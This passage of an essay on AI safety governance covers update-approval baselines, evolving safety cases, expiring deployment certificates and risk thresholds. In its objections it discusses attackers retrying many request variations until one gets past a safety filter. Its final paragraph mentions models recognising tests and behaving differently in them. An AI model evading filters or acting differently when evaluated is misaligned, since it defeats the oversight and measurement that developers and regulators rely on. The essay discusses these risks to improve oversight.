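*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tests the choice of baseline in simulations. Its hypothetical device sorts patients into sick and healthy. An update could lower either the share of sick patients it found or the share of healthy patients it cleared by up to five percentage points, if it improved the other figure. The simulated manufacturer submitted updates that each made one figure 2.5 points worse and the other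 1.25 points better, alternating between the two, so every pair of updates lowered both figures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both figures decline, and the device ended up significantly worse than the original. Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*.

Always comparing updates with the original device works poorly once the device has improved a lot, because a bad update can still pass. In another simulation, the updates got better for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. This policy performed about as badly as approving every update, while comparing each update with the last approved version gave the best average performance of any policy.

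Feng and colleagues' own policies required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in a window of 15 rounds. These policies controlled the decline and still approved most of the useful updates. A simpler equivalent for the office assistant would be to report its margin alongside those of the release version and the best version since. The report would then show a later fall from 0.61 points to 0.54, even though the margin at release was also 0.54.

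The simulations used a patient population that did not change. Feng and colleagues warned that if the ranking of versions keeps changing along with the population, old data are of little use for predicting the future, and it becomes difficult even to define a bad approval. An AI assistant whose users change every month may be close to this situation. The developer can partly protect itself by running the old and new versions on the same current tasks, instead of comparing today's result with a figure from last year.

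### Safety cases that stay up to date

A margin report would be one piece of evidence in a larger argument, called a safety case. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases because a developer must explain why its tests show that the system is safe enough, and must presume that it is unsafe until the argument succeeds. Each developer can also choose the evidence that suits its system. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases create false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, although most practitioners believe they do.

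Lee and colleagues want the safety case to change whenever the system does. Software would update it after each round of design or testing, a government body or accredited reviewer would check it separately, and a registry would preserve the approved versions. The registry matters most for a changing margin, because an inspector could look up the release baseline without asking the developer.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a more basic criticism. In older industries, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is scrapped. The paper finds that researchers working on advanced AI mostly use safety cases to justify a release, by arguing that tests of the finished model turned up nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers can point to the decisions that made a crash unlikely, as well as to tests in which the aircraft didn't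 crash. Without a record of such decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer had already decided.

The criticism applies to margin reports too. A test result of four leaks in 2,000 tasks doesn't show why the assistant leaks or what the developer did to prevent it. The second report is useful if it leads the developer to redesign how the assistant searches its notes, but it is only paper safety if the developer rewrites the test tasks instead.

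OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any run of *reinforcement learning* (training that rewards a model for good results) on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because unexpected new behaviour appears at each level of ability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

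*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the checks in the guidelines. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the claims. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately start a plan to pause all affected training. This last rule is an expiry condition that, unlike the EU Code's version, has a consequence attached.

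However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) fills part of the gap by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. A model already in public use has no further stage to enter, so its reviews have to be scheduled by date and prompted by changes.

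### Permission that expires

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes giving those dates legal force. Saparning argues that audits and published test results describe a system but don't settle whether anyone may use it in a particular hospital or power grid. Under his scheme, an approved system would get a digital certificate for one use in one jurisdiction, with an expiry date. An authority could suspend the certificate after a serious incident, after a change beyond the approved scope, or if the evidence turned out to be wrong. Hospitals and insurers could check it automatically. He expects insurers to be the main enforcers, because few organisations would run a system that nobody would insure.

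The system would receive five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. It would need to reach the threshold on all five, so excellent records could not make up for weak human control. In safety-critical uses, even the lower end of each score's confidence interval would have to reach the threshold, which applies the same caution as subtracting an uncertainty allowance.

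Nobody has tried this. Saparning defines the risk score as expected harm, but his formula approves systems with high scores. Taken literally, it would favour the most dangerous systems, so he presumably means higher scores to indicate less expected harm. He also doesn't explain how to measure qualities such as alignment on a scale of 0 to 100.

The expiry date is the most useful part of the proposal. A model's limit should be set in days, rather than in flights or hours like an aircraft's, because attackers learn new methods and programmers build better tools even if nobody uses the model. A calendar date is a crude way to allow for this, but setting one requires no theory of how models fail. It also discourages delay, because a developer that postponed its test would lose its permission to operate, unlike a reactor operator that puts off testing its vessel steel.

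### Where the acceptance limit comes from

The 1 per cent limit in the example is arbitrary. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend starting from a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. Other industries have such thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

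Suppose the office assistant's developer will tolerate ten leaks a month. The assistant handles 100,000 tasks a month, and 1 per cent of them are as difficult as those in the test. If all the leaks come from those 1,000 difficult tasks, it can leak in 1 per cent of them, which is the limit used in the example. If use then grows tenfold, a 1 per cent leak rate would cause 100 leaks a month, so the limit has to fall to 0.1 per cent. All three reports would then show a negative margin, even though the assistant had not changed. Testing it on 2,000 tasks without a leak would not show that it met the new limit, because the upper bound would still be 0.15 per cent. The developer would need about 3,000 tasks with no leaks just to reach the limit.

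Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds would direct attention to harm instead of a proxy for it, and would let companies compare dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units. Setting the thresholds in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Their main reservation is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably, so they advise companies to base most decisions on capability thresholds and to use risk thresholds to help set them.

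They also suggest setting several thresholds at different levels. Crossing a lower one might require the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run a larger set of tests, possibly with outside testers. These lower thresholds are action levels, and they suit uncertain estimates well because a mistaken notification does little harm compared with a mistaken ban.

### Objections

Nobody knows a law that links an AI model's use to its failures, as the embrittlement formula links neutron dose to brittle steel, so the "predicted change" in the report is little better than a guess outside the conditions the developer has tested. Several of the older systems work without such a law because they rely on frequent measurement. The Basel test doesn't depend on a theory of why bank models go wrong, and the rules for twin-engine aircraft are based on counts of engine shutdowns. Even the embrittlement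 formula proved unreliable where data were thin. An AI developer can also do without a law if it tests often and treats untested conditions as unknown, but it loses the long warning that a reactor operator gets, which can be many years.

Attackers are a harder problem because, unlike steel, they change their methods in response to the safeguards. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000. Even if a report stated that rate accurately, an attacker who tried 1,000 independent variations would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Once the attacker has found one that works, the failure rate for that request may be close to 100 per cent. A better measure would be how much time or money skilled testers need to break the safeguard, with the result expiring as soon as somebody publishes a new method. That would still only record what those testers managed, and would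 not guarantee that the next attacker would need as much. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and that attempts to carry the method from one to the other have run into practical difficulties. A margin report should cover accidental failures and deliberate attacks separately.

A single number can also hide dangers that nobody measured. The assistant could stop leaking private details and start deleting files, and its margin would appear to improve. The remedy is to report a separate margin for each failure and never average them, as in Saparning's scheme, but this helps only with failures somebody has thought of. OpenAI's proposal to base shared thresholds on perplexity has the same weakness, although OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that developers should use perplexity alongside other evaluations.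 According to InfoCom, a Greek news site citing TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

A developer has little incentive to run a test that can only shrink the reported margin. The uncertainty allowance partly corrects this, because testing fewer tasks also reduces the margin. One leak in 500 tasks at release would have left a margin of 0.05 points instead of 0.54. Skipping a test should carry a larger penalty, and the report could copy the Basel rule that counts a day with missing data as a failure.

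None of this stops a developer from choosing easy tasks. Koessler and colleagues expected that thresholds would tempt companies to produce low estimates, and suggested that regulators check these estimates or require more varied and external assessors. They also suggested splitting a danger into steps and having a different assessor estimate each one. For the assistant, an outside body could write new tasks each quarter and keep them secret until the test.

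Publishing a shrinking margin might help attackers, especially if the report names the tool responsible. The risk depends on the failure. A leak rate for an office assistant would help an attacker little, but a description of the requests that defeat a biology filter could be dangerous. The regulator could receive the full report, while the public saw only the margin, the date and the direction of change. For a dangerous weakness, publication could wait until the restriction was in place. If details were withheld, though, independent researchers could not check the test, and the public would have to trust that the regulator had done so.

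Cost is the objection with the most evidence behind it. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter standards for research environments have caused "significant costs and delays", on top of the computing its new monitoring uses. OpenAI says its new requirements, including safety cases, slow down releases. But these are the costs of monitoring and containment. Running 2,000 automated tasks would be cheap by comparison, and most of the expense of a margin report would come from writing good tasks and having people judge the doubtful results. A developer that updates its model weekly could run the automated test each time and write a full report only when the margin fell by a set amount from the release baseline, when it crossed the action level, or when the last report expired.

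Competition makes any burden harder to bear. OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluation had "a real competitive cost", and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies keep comparable standards. The argument is sound, even though a company has an interest in presenting its own caution as a sacrifice. If only one developer had to file a margin report, it would be at a disadvantage for having measured its margin, and rivals that published nothing would look safer.

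### What carries over

Record-keeping carries over best to AI models. Even without a theory of failure, a developer can record the exact configuration, keep the original baseline, schedule the next test, set an action level and state what would make the evidence expire. This applies to hacking ability as well as to leaks. For example, a developer that can't say how far a model is from a threshold could still record which harness it used and agree to test again when a better one appears.

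A remaining margin in percentage points makes sense only if testers can recognise the failure, if it happens often enough to count, and if the test tasks resemble real ones. Emails sent without approval and leaks from stored notes meet these conditions, but catastrophes are too rare to count. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets a limit of a one in 10 million probability per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, which no practical number of trials could measure directly. The developer has to argue from smaller claims, such as that the model cannot complete a necessary step, and can give a numerical margin only for the claims it can test.

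The numbers will also be misleading if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tracking how often a model recognises a test and setting thresholds that block progress. A margin report could list this recognition rate next to the failure rate.
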